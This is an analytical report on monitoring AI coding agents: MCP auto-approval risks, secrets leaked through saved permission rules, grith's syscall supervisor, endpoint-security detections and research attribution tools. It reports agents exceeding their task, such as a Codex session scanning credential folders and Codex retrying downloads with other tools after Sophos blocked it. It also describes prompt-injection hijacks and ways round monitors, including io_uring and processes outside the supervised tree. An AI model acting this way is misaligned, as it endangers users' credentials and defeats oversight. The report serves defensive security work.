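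Anthropic's position is harder to defend because Claude Code gives a clearer warning about another setting. If a project's settings would turn on `bypassPermissions`, the user sees a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. No such warning appears when a project's settings approve its own MCP servers, although those servers can act without any decision by the model. Anthropic told Adversa AI that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. That may explain why the designs differ, but it doesn't give the user any more information about the servers.

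Anthropic's argument depends on someone accepting the prompt, so it is harder to apply to automated runs. When Claude Code runs through its official GitHub Action, there is no terminal to show the prompt, and the action enables the project's MCP servers automatically. In a test on its own repository, Adversa AI had an MCP server send the build machine's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an outside address. The person who set up the workflow may have trusted the repository as it was then, but it is hard to treat that as consent to every later pull request from a stranger.

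Adversa AI advises against running Claude Code automatically on untrusted pull requests. On developers' machines, an administrator can allow only named servers through managed settings, which override anything in the repository.

### "Don't ask again" and the saved command

Answering an approval prompt can also write to a file. When a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. The rule may be a pattern that covers all `npm test` commands, for example, or the exact command. If an exact command contains a password, the password is saved in the file in plain text. The user has seen the command in the prompt but may not realise that approving it this way creates a lasting copy.

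The security company Apiiro published a study of these files on 5 November 2026. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, the study found 104,185 copies in 103,617 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 1,122 copies (1.1%) contained at least one secret. They held 1,379 distinct secrets in total, including 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud services.

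Apiiro's larger figure, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, also includes secrets found in older versions of the file, settings that teams share deliberately, and saved agent transcripts. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* presents this total as if all the secrets came from the 104,185 settings files. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

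The share of settings files that contain secrets depends on where researchers look. In April, the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that 428 packages contained the settings file and that 33 of the files (7.7%) included credentials. Neither percentage measures how many Claude Code users have secrets in their settings, because both studies covered only published files.

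#### How a local file becomes public

Claude Code tries to keep the file out of git by adding it to the user's personal list of ignored files. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* points out that this does not protect copies of the project on other machines, because Claude Code does not add the file to the project's own `.gitignore`. Git also keeps tracking the file if someone has already committed it.

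Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said the exposed files must have been "manually created and checked in", since Claude Code makes git ignore the ones it creates. Gaps in that protection could also explain the exposure, and two findings support this. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, another security company, checked about 3,000 cases and found that every secret was in a rule with the exact form the permission prompt produces. The commits do not show whether a user asked Claude to include the file, but the rules are strong evidence that its contents came from approvals.

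GitGuardian also counted 31,088 distinct credentials in files people uploaded to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, of which 5,343 worked when it detected them. This is far more than Apiiro found, at least partly because GitGuardian included material that is no longer public. The monthly number fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian does not know why.

Ordinary secret scanners catch only some of these leaks. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. These tools look mainly for recognisable key formats, and a password in the middle of a command may look like any other word.

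Cherny said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem, including basic secret scanning, and recommended auto mode over saved rules. When a reader pointed out that auto mode could expose secrets the same way, he replied, "Yeah good catch". Apiiro advises users to replace every exposed credential, since deleting the file leaves copies in git's history. It also advises them to put secrets in environment variables. The saved rule then contains the variable's name without its value, like the telemetry entry in Holmwood's test.

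## A month of sessions under a system-call supervisor

The prompts in Wiz's tests named a link but not the file it pointed to. A supervisor that runs underneath the harness can prompt later, when a program requests a particular file from the kernel. grith runs its own coding sessions under the supervisor it makes. Its articles include totals from 29 days on one developer's machine and an account of a Codex session that appeared to search the whole disk for credentials. The articles give counts and examples from grith's log but don't include the log.

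### From system call to decision

In its simplest form, ptrace stops a program before and after every system call. A Node.js program makes hundreds of thousands of calls just to start, according to grith's *Syscall interception*, so an agent supervised this way would be too slow to use. grith therefore uses seccomp, the Linux facility for filtering a process's system calls, to have the kernel pick out the calls worth stopping.

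When a developer runs `grith exec codex`, grith creates a new process, which installs the seccomp filter and then starts Codex. Every process that Codex starts inherits the filter. The filter lets most system calls run without interruption, but the supervisor watches 87 kinds, including those that open files, list directories, connect to the network and start programs. Before the kernel carries out one of these, ptrace stops the thread (a line of execution inside a process) that made the call, and the supervisor reads the call's arguments.

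The supervisor then runs up to 18 checks on the call, each returning a number. grith's *Supervising AI agents with seccomp-BPF and ptrace* describes three phases. The first examines fixed features such as the path and the type of operation. The second searches for patterns such as known key formats and destructive commands, and the third considers the session's earlier behaviour. No language model takes part, so instructions hidden in a README cannot change the supervisor's decision.

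The supervisor acts on the sum of the numbers. According to grith's *Filter overview*, it allows a call that scores 3.0 or less, holds one that scores more than 3.0 and up to 8.0, and denies anything higher. One check scores paths that appear to hold secrets. The table shows some of its values for reads, from grith's *Sensitive path heuristic*.

| Path | Score for a read |
|---|---|
| Another process's environ file | 4.5 |
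| Anything in `.ssh/`, `.aws/`, `.gnupg/` or `.docker/` | 4.0 |
| Key files such as `.pem` and `id_rsa` | 4.0 |
| `credentials.json`, `secrets.yaml` | 3.5 |
| `.env` | 3.0 |
| A file name that contains a word such as "token" | 2.8 |
| Most files in `/etc` | 0.5 |

If the supervisor denies a call, the program receives an ordinary permission error and keeps running. It typically tries again or takes another route. If the supervisor holds a call, the calling thread waits until a person answers or the review times out, by default after 300 seconds. Only that thread stops, so a program with several threads can keep opening other files while the prompt is on the screen. grith's documentation specifies this, though its engineering article says less precisely that a hold freezes the process.

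The supervisor doesn't intercept `read` and `write` calls, because programs make too many of them. It can prevent a program from opening a file, but once it allows the open, it doesn't record what the program reads. grith's strace recordings in March had the same limit. The supervisor also covers only the process tree it started, so if an agent gets a program that was already running to act for it, the supervisor doesn't record that program's operations. grith blocks some known ways of doing this and recommends a virtual machine or container for code that a developer doesn't trust at all.

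### Two million events

Over the 29 days, the supervisor recorded 2,129,319 events, most from Claude Code and Codex, and denied 18,518 (0.87%). grith's *73% of What We Blocked in a Month Was One Syscall* breaks down the denials.

| Denied operation | Events | Share of denials |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to set up io_uring | 13,613 | 73.5% |
| File reads | 2,301 | 12.4% |
| Network connections | 2,042 | 11.0% |
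| Everything else | 562 | 3.0% |

grith calculated the shares for each of 120 Claude Code sessions in a second article, *98% of What Claude Code Does, I Never See*. In the median session, the supervisor allowed 98.4% of operations, denied 0.9% and held 0.27% for the developer. The supervisor held reads of, among others, folders for SSH, AWS and GnuPG keys, and the `.env` file of a production project that Claude Code was not working on.

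#### 98.4% of what?

grith describes the 98.4% as a share of everything the agent did. The log probably contains much less than that. By default, according to grith's *Logging and audit retention*, it includes the events that the supervisor scored and a short entry for each routine program start, but no routine file reads or writes. A fuller setting adds those, at about 100 MB per day. The articles don't say which setting the machine used. With the default, the 98.4% leaves out most of the agent's ordinary file activity, and the true share of allowed operations would be higher still.

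A high share is also weak evidence that the supervisor made the right decisions. grith writes that it allowed these operations "silently and safely", but doesn't report checking a sample of them. In a log of this size, if the score were too low for one event in 10,000, about 200 operations that should have triggered a prompt would have gone through.

The number of prompts is also hard to judge from a percentage. grith says that 0.27% means at most "a handful" per session. In its io_uring article, grith counts 150 Claude Code sessions and 31 Codex sessions, but doesn't explain why the other article has only 120 from Claude Code. If nearly all the events came from these 181 sessions, the average session had almost 12,000 events, and 0.27% of that is about 32 prompts. The typical session may have been much shorter, but grith doesn't give its length. Even 32 prompts in a long session would be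 an improvement on a harness that asks about every command.

grith also says that every held operation involved a credential store. Its own description of the product contradicts this, because the supervisor also holds writes outside the working folder and connections to new destinations.

#### An unusual machine

All the sessions ran on the machine where grith develops its supervisor. An agent working on a program that detects stolen credentials will handle more files with words like "secret" and "token" in their names than an agent working on a web shop. The percentages may not apply to other developers, and the articles give no data for a comparison.

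grith says that none of the held reads it lists belonged to a task it had set. That is the developer's judgement, and the log cannot confirm it, because it contains neither the user's prompts nor the model's output.

#### A clue about the environ scan

The figures bear on whether newer versions of Claude Code still try to open the environ file of every process, which grith's earlier tests left open. The supervisor scores each such attempt at 4.5 and should hold it. About 750 held attempts would make up more than 6% of an average session, far above the median of 0.27%, and the developer would have faced hundreds of prompts.

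Claude Code may therefore have stopped scanning, at least in most sessions. But the supervisor's built-in profile for Claude Code automatically allows its routine operations, and grith may have counted the scan as one of them. It may also have added the rule for environ files after some of these sessions.

### The credential search in a Codex session

grith's *Wait*, published in August 2026, describes a session in which Codex was investigating a DNS bug in the supervisor's own code. The developer had started Codex with `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, so neither its prompts nor its sandbox was active. Codex was reading source files and design documents and had made a few web searches. Then the supervisor began to ask about files in `~/.aws`, `~/.ssh` and `~/.gnupg`, and in projects unrelated to the task.

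According to the log, a process in Codex's process tree carried out 2,090 file and directory operations across the home directory and `/usr/lib` between 13:13:08 and 13:17:43. About half an hour later, a second set of operations covered `/usr/share`, `/usr/src` and the kernel headers, the files that describe the kernel's programming interfaces.

The four and a half minutes probably include time spent waiting for the developer. The excerpt that grith published shows a read of GnuPG's key folder at 13:13:18, then a read in `~/.aws` 100 seconds later, at 13:14:58. The supervisor held the first read, so the thread could not continue until someone answered. Without the supervisor, the same search might have finished much sooner.

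#### What the supervisor allowed and held

The supervisor allowed 2,063 of the operations, all with a score of 2.8. grith's examples are harmless, such as build files for a Rust library called `spl-token-2022`, type definitions for Docker and a published OAuth library with a folder named `Token`. The supervisor held 11 operations on the SSH, AWS and GnuPG folders and the other project's secrets, and grith says Codex never read any of them. The GnuPG and AWS folders scored 8.0, the highest score that leads to a prompt instead of a denial. The article doesn't explain the other 16 of the 2,090 operations.

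In the second wave, the supervisor held reads of `/usr/share/dns/root.key`, two password files for the PPP network protocol and a certificate for a GnuPG key server. The first is the public key of the internet's root DNS zone, which isn't secret. Files in `/usr/share` come with installed software and are normally the same on every machine, so they are unlikely to contain a user's own passwords. By then the session's counter showed 5,096 calls, 53 held and 7 denied.

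grith concludes that nothing left the machine. The log supports a narrower claim, that the process could not open the held folders while it waited. The supervisor doesn't record what a program reads or sends, and Codex was exchanging data with OpenAI's servers throughout the session. If the model had asked for the search, the file names from the 2,063 allowed operations could have reached it as a result.

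grith also presents its supervisor as the only thing between the search and the developer's keys, because the flag had removed Codex's own protection. But Codex's default sandbox leaves most files readable, so the search might have gone through just as easily with the default settings. The sandbox's network limits would have made it harder for a command to send the contents anywhere except back to the model.

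#### Tracing the operations to Codex's tree

grith first had to rule out that unrelated malware on the machine was responsible. Linux lets a process have only one tracer at a time and shows that tracer's number in the process's `status` file, in a field called `TracerPid`. For Codex, the field contained the number of the `grith exec codex` process. Since the supervisor receives calls only from processes that it traces, malware elsewhere on the machine could not have added entries to this session's log.

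This is good evidence that the operations came from the tree, and much better than matching events by time, as grith first did in its "ok" tests. grith also looked at which processes were running and found only ones it expected: Codex, a helper that runs code written by the model, a `find` command, and four copies of an `npm exec` command for the Playwright MCP server.

Its search for tampering inside Codex is weaker. No environment variable had injected extra code, all the loaded libraries came from the usual system folders, and the program file's modification time matched the installation. But an attacker can set a modification time to any value, and a package that was already malicious when npm installed it would also have a matching time. Comparing the file's cryptographic hash with that of OpenAI's release would have been more convincing.

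#### Why no child process appeared

The log had no entry for the start of any program that could have done the search. grith concludes that no such program ran and that code written by the model read the folders directly, inside Codex's own execution engine.

*Code mode on v8*, a change to Codex's source code preserved in a copy from April 2026, casts doubt on this. It tells the model that its JavaScript runs in isolation, without access to files or the network. Such a script has to call one of Codex's other tools to read a file, and if it calls the shell tool, a child process reads the file. OpenAI may have changed this design before grith's session, but grith doesn't explain how the script would have opened files itself.

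The second comes from grith's own article. While investigating, grith found that its log could miss programs started with `posix_spawn`, a common way to create a process, and that Codex starts its direct children this way. A program may therefore have started even if the log has no entry for it. The `find` command in the list of running processes was one such program, and grith says Codex was using it to look for notes about the DNS bug. Codex's own compiled code could also have searched the folders without a child process, such as through a built-in file search.

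The saved transcript might show whether the model requested the search. If it did, the transcript should contain a shell command or script that led to the search. In the mode described in the source code, the model can run its other tools from inside a script, so a command might be easy to overlook in the list of steps but still appear in the script's text. grith says no tool call for the search was visible and Codex did not log it, but does not quote the transcript.

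#### Why all 707 folders had suspicious names

grith calls one finding "the smoking gun". The process touched 707 different directories, and every one of them had a word such as "secret", "token" or "credential" in its path, or was a known location for keys. An innocent search, grith argues, would have produced thousands of ordinary paths.

It would not have produced them in this log because, as grith says in the same passage, the log kept only operations that had triggered one of the supervisor's checks. The 2,063 allowed operations scored 2.8, exactly what the rule for suspicious file names gives to a read. If the process had listed 100,000 folders, the log would have contained only those with suspicious names.

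The finding can be put in terms of probability. Let *L* be a log in which every path looks like a secret, *T* a targeted search for credentials and *B* a broad search of the disk. Because of the way the supervisor selects its entries,

P(*L* | *T*) ≈ P(*L* | *B*) ≈ 1

The ratio of the two is about 1, so seeing *L* should not change anyone's estimate of which search took place. The number of ordinary folders the process opened would help, but the log doesn't include it.

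grith concedes that a broad search is possible and argues that the effect on the disk was the same either way. That is true of the credential folders. But its list of proven facts still includes the suspicious names, and the later article on Claude Code drops the reservation altogether, saying that the process read "anything whose name looked like a secret".

#### A broad search, an injected instruction or a compromised package

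A broad file search is the most likely explanation. A program that searches for a file by name opens each folder to list its contents but does not need to open the files inside. That fits the first wave, in which the targets the supervisor held look like folders. GnuPG's `private-keys-v1.d` is a folder with one file per key, and `~/.aws/cli` is normally a folder too. Grith's examples do not include `~/.aws/credentials`, the file where Amazon's command-line tool usually stores long-term keys and where a thief would probably look first.

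The second wave opened individual files, as a search through file contents does. Someone looking for passwords would be unlikely to search the kernel headers, but Codex had a reason to. It had been reading about `AF_PACKET`, a type of network socket that the headers define.

On the same machine, the supervisor also held Claude Code's reads of `~/.aws/cli`, `~/.aws/login`, `~/.ssh/keys` and `~/.gnupg/private-keys-v1.d`, the same four locations it protected from Codex. Two agents from different companies are more likely to have reached them through ordinary searches than through two separate attacks.

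This explanation works only if the `find` command that grith saw started at the top of the file system, because it searched from its current folder downward and would have had to cover both the home directory and `/usr/lib`. Grith doesn't say where it started. Another search could have been responsible, but nobody has published a record of one. Even if the search was innocent, it went much further than a bug in one repository required.

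An attacker could also have planted an instruction in a page or file that Codex read, as its web searches had brought outside text into the session. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays grith's report of such an attack, in which an AI bot followed an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue. This gave the attacker the means to publish a compromised version of the coding agent Cline, which users downloaded about 4,000 times. In the Codex session, grith found no sign of a planted instruction, but it doesn't report examining the pages that Codex had read, where one might be found.

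The remaining possible explanation is a malicious package in Codex's process tree. Codex's configuration fetched the latest version of the Playwright server from npm, and the log would show anything that package did as part of Codex's tree. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* reports on an earlier npm package that sent users' Codex login tokens to an attacker. That package took one known kind of credential, whereas the process in grith's session spent minutes going through build files and system folders. Poorly written malware might do the same. If Claude Code loaded the same Playwright package, a compromise could explain the reads in both agents' sessions, but grith found no evidence of one.

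The log cannot show intent, as grith acknowledges. A request to open `~/.gnupg/private-keys-v1.d` looks the same whether its purpose was to get the keys or to find a text file about DNS. grith's article contains no comment from OpenAI and doesn't mention asking for one. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly.

### io_uring and the limits of call-by-call filters

The supervisor most often denied programs the use of io_uring, which was unrelated to credentials. A program that uses io_uring puts file and network operations in a queue it shares with the kernel, so they bypass a filter that watches for `openat` and `connect` calls.

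The kernel still checks whether the user may open a file, so this gives a program no new rights. But sandboxes that rely on seccomp to forbid certain files or connections become much less effective, as do supervisors like grith's. grith therefore refuses every attempt to set up a queue, without scoring it first. Programs that try to use io_uring for speed then fall back on ordinary system calls, which the supervisor can check.

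This fixed rule is the main reason io_uring accounts for 73% of the denials. The supervisor evaluates each file read separately and allows most, but it never allows io_uring. Retries after a denial may have raised the count further. Without io_uring, the month's denials fall to 4,905, or 0.23% of all events. The denial rate in the median Claude Code session, 0.9% of operations, is therefore a poor measure of dangerous behaviour.

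| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 150 | 31 |
| Sessions with an attempt to set up io_uring | 137 | 31 |
| Attempts | 11,162 | 2,451 |

The median session made 8 or 9 attempts to use io_uring, while the mean was about 75, so a small number of sessions produced most of the total. The busiest made 1,713 in two and a half hours. No session in grith's log matched its warning that agents use io_uring "thousands of times a session".

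grith doesn't think that either agent was trying to escape. Software libraries that handle many file and network operations at once often choose the fastest method the system offers, and io_uring is a common choice. The developers of a program that uses such a library may not know that it does this. The regularity of the attempts fits this explanation. They occurred in 93% of sessions, during ordinary work, and an attack would hardly be so evenly spread. But grith did not trace the attempts to a particular library.

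The attempts may not come from the agents' own code, because the log covers the entire process tree, including the build tools and test programs that an agent starts. Claude Code made no attempts in grith's "ok" sessions. This suggests that many of the attempts in longer sessions came from programs it started for its tasks, or from parts of Claude Code that a one-word reply doesn't use.

Docker and containerd, two widely used programs for running containers, block io_uring in their default seccomp profiles. grith says that Docker has done this since version 25.0, and that Google has disabled io_uring in Android, in ChromeOS and on its production servers. It presents these decisions as agreement that io_uring and seccomp sandboxes don't work together. Docker's documentation gives a different reason, which is that attackers can exploit security flaws in io_uring to break out of a container.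 If the kernel's developers fixed those flaws, Docker's reason for blocking io_uring would no longer apply, but grith's still would.

A developer who runs an agent in a container with an older version of Docker or a custom profile should check that the profile blocks io_uring. Recordings made without a supervisor can also miss files opened through io_uring. Nothing prevented the agents in grith's March tests from using it, and if they or their child processes opened files that way, grith's file counts for both agents are too low.

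## Coding agents in endpoint security data

grith's month of data came from one developer's machine. Companies that sell endpoint security software receive events from many customers' machines, although they focus on events that match a detection rule, which describes behaviour typical of attackers. Coding agents now trigger some of these rules. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* analyses seven days of such matches on Windows machines in June 2026. Sophos has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells the software that applied the rules. Sophos also sells a product for discovering and controlling AI use.

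### A week of blocked actions

Sophos's software has blocking rules, which stop an action, and silent rules, which only record it. For its main chart, Sophos took the blocking rules triggered by AI agents' process trees and grouped them by tactic, the attacker's goal as defined in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. It counted unique machines, so a computer that triggered the same rule 500 times should count once.

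| Tactic | Share of blocking-rule hits |
|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% |
| Execution | 28.8% |
| "Disrupt" (Sophos's own category) | 4.1% |
| Everything else | 10.9% |

The "Disrupt" cases Sophos examined all involved programs with a low reputation score, and none appeared malicious. In the credential access category, the leading rule, which fires when a process decrypts credentials stored by a browser, accounted for 42.6%.

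These shares do not measure how often agents touch credentials. Sophos does not say how many machines ran an agent or how many of those triggered a rule, so the 56.2% could come from one machine in ten or one in ten thousand. An agent that opened thousands of files without matching a rule would not appear in the chart.

The shares also depend on which behaviours Sophos chooses to block. Credential access was the largest group among blocked actions, but among the silent rules the largest were evasion (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%), the tactic of communicating with a compromised machine.

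The number of machines may have been small. The smallest total that fits the published shares of the four credential rules is 47 (20, 17, 6 and 4), and the smallest that fits the shares of the three tactics in the table is 73. Multiples of these totals would give the same percentages, so the real numbers may be much larger.

One week of data can't show a trend, though Sophos writes that the shift in its customer data is not large yet "but the trend line is clear". Sophos itself calls the study a "first-pass, short signal dump", and The Hacker News warns that the study covers one vendor's customers, not the whole industry.

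*Fake AI, real malware*, a separate Sophos review of customer cases, reports 86 cases that analysts tagged for AI involvement in the year to 29 June 2026. Of these, 34 were real attacks, 25 were harmless developer tools that had triggered detections, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Most of the attacks used fake AI software as bait and did not involve a working agent. These counts do not give a rate of false alarms per agent either, but they show that such alarms take up analysts' time.

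### Four blocked actions

Sophos published process trees and command lines but no transcripts, so what the users saw has to be inferred from how the harnesses work.

The browser rule's main example involves GStack, a set of add-on skills for coding agents. Its `/browse` skill lets an agent control a browser. Under Claude Code, a shell started `browse.exe`, which started Node.js, which started PowerShell. PowerShell then decrypted browser data through the Data Protection API, the Windows service that protects a user's stored secrets. The transcript probably contained a browse command and its result, but not the PowerShell process. Sophos considers the event almost certainly harmless. But PowerShell received the encrypted data through standard input, so the command line doesn't identify it. Neither the transcript nor the endpoint records would normally show what the skill did with the decrypted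 result.

In another case, someone had started Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Sophos recorded commands that closed browser processes, followed by a Python script called `decrypt_wp_pass.py` that accessed browser data. The same process tree included `cmdkey /list`, which lists saved entries and user names without the passwords, although Sophos says it dumps stored credentials. The transcript probably contained all these commands, and the script's text too if the model had written it. It could also have shown whether the user had asked for help with a lost password. Neither the transcript nor the endpoint data could prove that the user was entitled to that password.

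Codex kept trying to download a Python installer from python.org after Sophos blocked its attempts. At 06:47:35, it tried `certutil`, a Windows certificate tool that can also fetch files. Sophos blocked that attempt and a further attempt one second later. Ten minutes after that, Codex tried several more variations, then switched to `bitsadmin`, a file-transfer tool, which Sophos also blocked.

Sophos says the agent chose these tools "unprompted", but the published events don't include the user's prompts. The user could have suggested a tool at the start or sent a new message during the ten-minute gap. The transcript would probably show whether the user did either, along with the errors Codex received. If those errors didn't mention security software, the events and the transcript together might still not show whether Codex knew it was working around a block.

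This kind of tool switching is weak evidence of either a person or a model, although Sophos says it separates a live attacker from a simple script. Huntress' *Codex Red* (2026) describes a malicious script that tried five download methods in turn until one worked.

In the fourth case, Cursor ran a PowerShell script that tried to write `Launch-EZConvert-ConsoleOnly.vbs` to the Windows startup folder, whose contents run when the user logs in. Sophos blocked the write but did not have the script's contents, so it could not confirm the purpose. The transcript probably contained the model's code and perhaps a request to start the EZConvert application automatically. Neither the transcript nor Sophos's data would establish whether EZConvert was safe.

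### A helpful agent, a hijacked agent or an intruder

An endpoint event typically records a program, its arguments, its user and its parent process. A helpful agent, an agent manipulated by an attacker, and an intruder using the developer's account can produce the same values in all four fields.

Huntress, which sells managed endpoint monitoring, found Codex and at least two attackers active on a developer's Linux machine at the same time. Codex ran a harmless `curl` command to check a web application on the machine. The command triggered a detection because an attacker might also use it to look for local services. One of the attackers used `curl` to download malware.

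In a case from 23 April 2026, an attacker appears to have tricked a user into having an agent run malware. Field Effect, another managed monitoring company, detected a Cursor session running Claude Code that downloaded a file, made it executable and ran it. The program stole passwords and SSH keys, and the first upload came less than two minutes after the first download. The user kept working with the agent throughout, so ordinary downloads and file accesses appeared between the malicious ones.

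An intruder can also start the agent. *Commanding attention* (Griggs, 2025) describes the s1ngularity attack on npm packages, in which attackers prompted AI tools on victims' machines to search for cryptocurrency wallets and keys. In such an attack, the search runs under a genuine coding agent, though the developer never asked for it. Griggs writes for Red Canary, which sells threat detection.

### What process ancestry adds

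Process ancestry helps an analyst distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that a browser looks the same in most logs whether a person or an agent opened it. The process tree shows whether the browser was started from the desktop or by an application such as Claude Cowork. CrowdStrike sells software that traces this ancestry.

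Process ancestry can link an action to an agent, but it does not show whose purpose the agent served. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that change an agent's own stored state. Process records correctly attributed the change to the agent in all 21 successful attacks and all 21 matching harmless runs. The records showed who changed which file but could not distinguish an attack from legitimate work.

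This limits the value of exceptions for known agents. The Hacker News suggests that administrators narrow some execution rules by parent process, working folder or the download source's reputation, while keeping credential rules strict. An exception based only on the parent process would also have covered the first malicious commands in Field Effect's case, because Cursor was their parent process.

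The process tree can also fail to link an action to the agent. Griggs had Claude Code create a file through an MCP server, first on the same machine and then on another. In the local test, the process tree linked the new file to Claude Code. In the remote test, the record was split between the two machines. The developer's machine recorded only an outgoing connection, while the other showed a Python process creating the file, with no agent above it.

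### Four days on one Mac

Sophos grouped events from many machines by rule. Elastic, which sells a competing endpoint product, joined events from one developer's Mac into a sequence. Its analysts found the machine through two searches, one starting from a domain's reputation and the other from behaviour alerts.

| Date in 2026 | Events |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Malware alerts on VPN and tunnel programs |
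| 21 July | A Python script contacted an analytics service; `cat` wrote to Claude Code's project memory |
| 22 July | Alerts about programs started by AI tools rose sharply |
| 23 July | Shells under Claude Code logged in to a web application through a tunnel, opened another tunnel and set up background jobs |

A tunnel service gives a program on a laptop a public web address. The laptop opens an outgoing connection to the service, which sends visitors' requests back through it, so nobody has to open a port in the firewall. On 23 July, a shell under Claude Code requested a login page at such an address until the page responded. The shell then sent a user name and password and requested figures labelled "spend". The background jobs were LaunchAgents, which macOS starts when the user logs in. They appeared to keep a local dashboard and its tunnels running, and a watchdog job ran every 60 seconds.

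The sequence made individual events easier to interpret. On its own, a `pgrep` command that lists processes could be an intruder's search for security software. Here it followed a login test and the creation of tunnels, so it looked more like a check that the services were still running. No single Elastic rule covered the whole sequence.

Elastic leaves open whether this was a developer managing a local dashboard with an agent's help or something more serious. The LaunchAgents had related names that included `server`, `lhr` and `tunnel`, and `lhr` matches the domain of the tunnel service used for the login. This suggests that the agent was testing the developer's own application through its public address, although an intruder could have chosen the same names. Even if a developer was responsible, an administrative application was open to the internet, and its password appeared in the command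 line, where Elastic's software recorded it.

The evidence for some steps in the sequence is weaker than for others. Elastic didn't capture the arguments of the tunnel program `cloudflared`, so it showed a typical command instead. The Python script ran under a shell that Elastic does not trace to Claude Code, and Elastic says the write to project memory may have happened hours before or after other activity. Either event could be unrelated to the rest, even though they share a machine and a date.

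Elastic first recorded the tunnel program `ngrok` under a shell, but because of the LaunchAgents, later activity appeared under `launchd`, the macOS program that starts background jobs. An analyst who saw only the later events would not find Claude Code in the process tree.

An alert that says only that an agent accessed the keychain, the macOS password store, needs context, because it would fit two of Elastic's shorter examples that differ widely. In one, Claude Code's process tree included a command that printed its own login token from the keychain, which Elastic notes is documented behaviour. In the other, on a different machine, a Cursor session tried to extract decrypted keychain data and filter it for credentials for MCP servers and Linear, a project-management service, but endpoint controls blocked the attempt.

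### The missing request

Claude Code's saved transcripts might have shown which reading of the Mac session was correct, but Elastic does not report examining them or asking the developer. Neither Elastic's article nor Sophos's includes a response from Anthropic or the maker of Cursor.

Huntress examined Codex's session logs. They contained the user's requests to build two web applications and a complaint about fan noise, which a hidden cryptocurrency miner was probably causing. Analysts could separate Codex's commands from the attackers' by comparing these logs with the times of the endpoint events. Huntress calls this context "essential" but says collecting it took time. It uses the case to promote its own analysts and monitoring software, which makes its admission that the analysts also needed Codex's logs more credible.

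OpenAI (2026) similarly says that endpoint security software reports a suspicious event, while Codex's logs help explain what the user and the agent intended. OpenAI gives both to an AI system that sorts alerts for its security team. It has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells Codex and offers these logs to business customers.

Zaitsev, who is more sceptical, told VentureBeat that observing actions is a "solvable problem" but determining intent is not, because language can be deceptive. That is a good reason to distrust an agent's explanation of its own behaviour, but an analyst can compare a saved request with the agent's actions without judging its motives. If the user asked for a change to one route file and the agent then read browser passwords, the mismatch is worth investigating however the agent explained it. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that makes this comparison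 (see "Research tools that link system events to the agent's instructions").

However, a matching request doesn't prove that an action was safe. In Field Effect's case, the user appears to have asked the agent to run the harmful commands, so the transcript may well have shown an agent following instructions, while the endpoint events showed the theft.

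## Research tools that link system events to the agent's instructions

Huntress's analysts compared Codex's session logs with endpoint events by hand, and Holmwood could join three records only because every test command contained a marker. Two research tools for Linux, both using eBPF, try to make such links automatically, without preparing the session first. AgentSight matches the model's replies to the system events that follow them. Agent-Warden tracks which processes and files an agent has affected, even after the agent has exited, and does not use the model's replies.

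### Reading model traffic before encryption

An ordinary network recording of a coding agent contains only encrypted data. Holmwood avoided this problem by using a proxy that Claude Code trusted. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead reads the text inside the agent's own process, before outgoing data is encrypted and after incoming data is decrypted.

Programs usually leave encryption to a library such as OpenSSL. The harness passes the plain text of a request to the library's `SSL_write` function and gets the decrypted reply from `SSL_read`. AgentSight places a probe called a uprobe on both functions. The kernel sets a breakpoint at the function's address, and when a thread reaches it, the kernel runs a small eBPF program that copies the text, then lets the function continue. The program can copy a request as soon as `SSL_write` starts, but it can copy a reply only when `SSL_read`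 returns. A model's reply arrives in many small pieces, which AgentSight puts back together.

AgentSight records kernel activity at the same time and requires no changes to the harness. It detects program starts through tracepoints, which are fixed recording points in the kernel's code. For calls such as `openat2`, `connect` and `execve`, it uses kprobes, which work like uprobes but on kernel functions. A filter inside the kernel follows each new process and discards events from outside the agent's process tree.

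### Joining a reply to the events that follow

Suppose the model asks for `sort results.csv`. AgentSight looks for three signs that a later event belongs to this reply:

- **Ancestry:** the `sort` process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** it starts within a short window after the reply, which Zheng and colleagues set at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** the name `results.csv` appears in the reply and again in the system calls that start `sort` and open the file.

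Programs that the harness starts for its own purposes, like the 26 in Holmwood's Windows capture, also meet the ancestry condition, and they can easily fall inside the time window too. The window can also exclude events that belong to the reply. If a user takes ten seconds to answer an approval prompt, the command starts long after the window has closed. Even without a prompt, the window can be too short. In Holmwood's control run, `cmd.exe` started 265 milliseconds after the call began, so a 500-millisecond window would include it but a 100-millisecond window would not.

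Matching arguments are stronger evidence, since two unrelated events seldom share a long file path. But the command `npm test` doesn't list the thousands of files that the tests open. The match also fails if the shell fills in a variable or a faulty route changes the command. In these cases, AgentSight can use only process ancestry and timing.

Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". They don't report how many of the links were correct, or how AgentSight decides when the signals disagree, so a link is better treated as a lead for an analyst to check. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, makes a narrower claim. Its links record which operation led to which, but not why. It contrasts them with AttriGuard, which replays a run under changed conditions to infer whether a tool call came from the user's request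 or from untrusted content, a causal test that timestamps can't provide.

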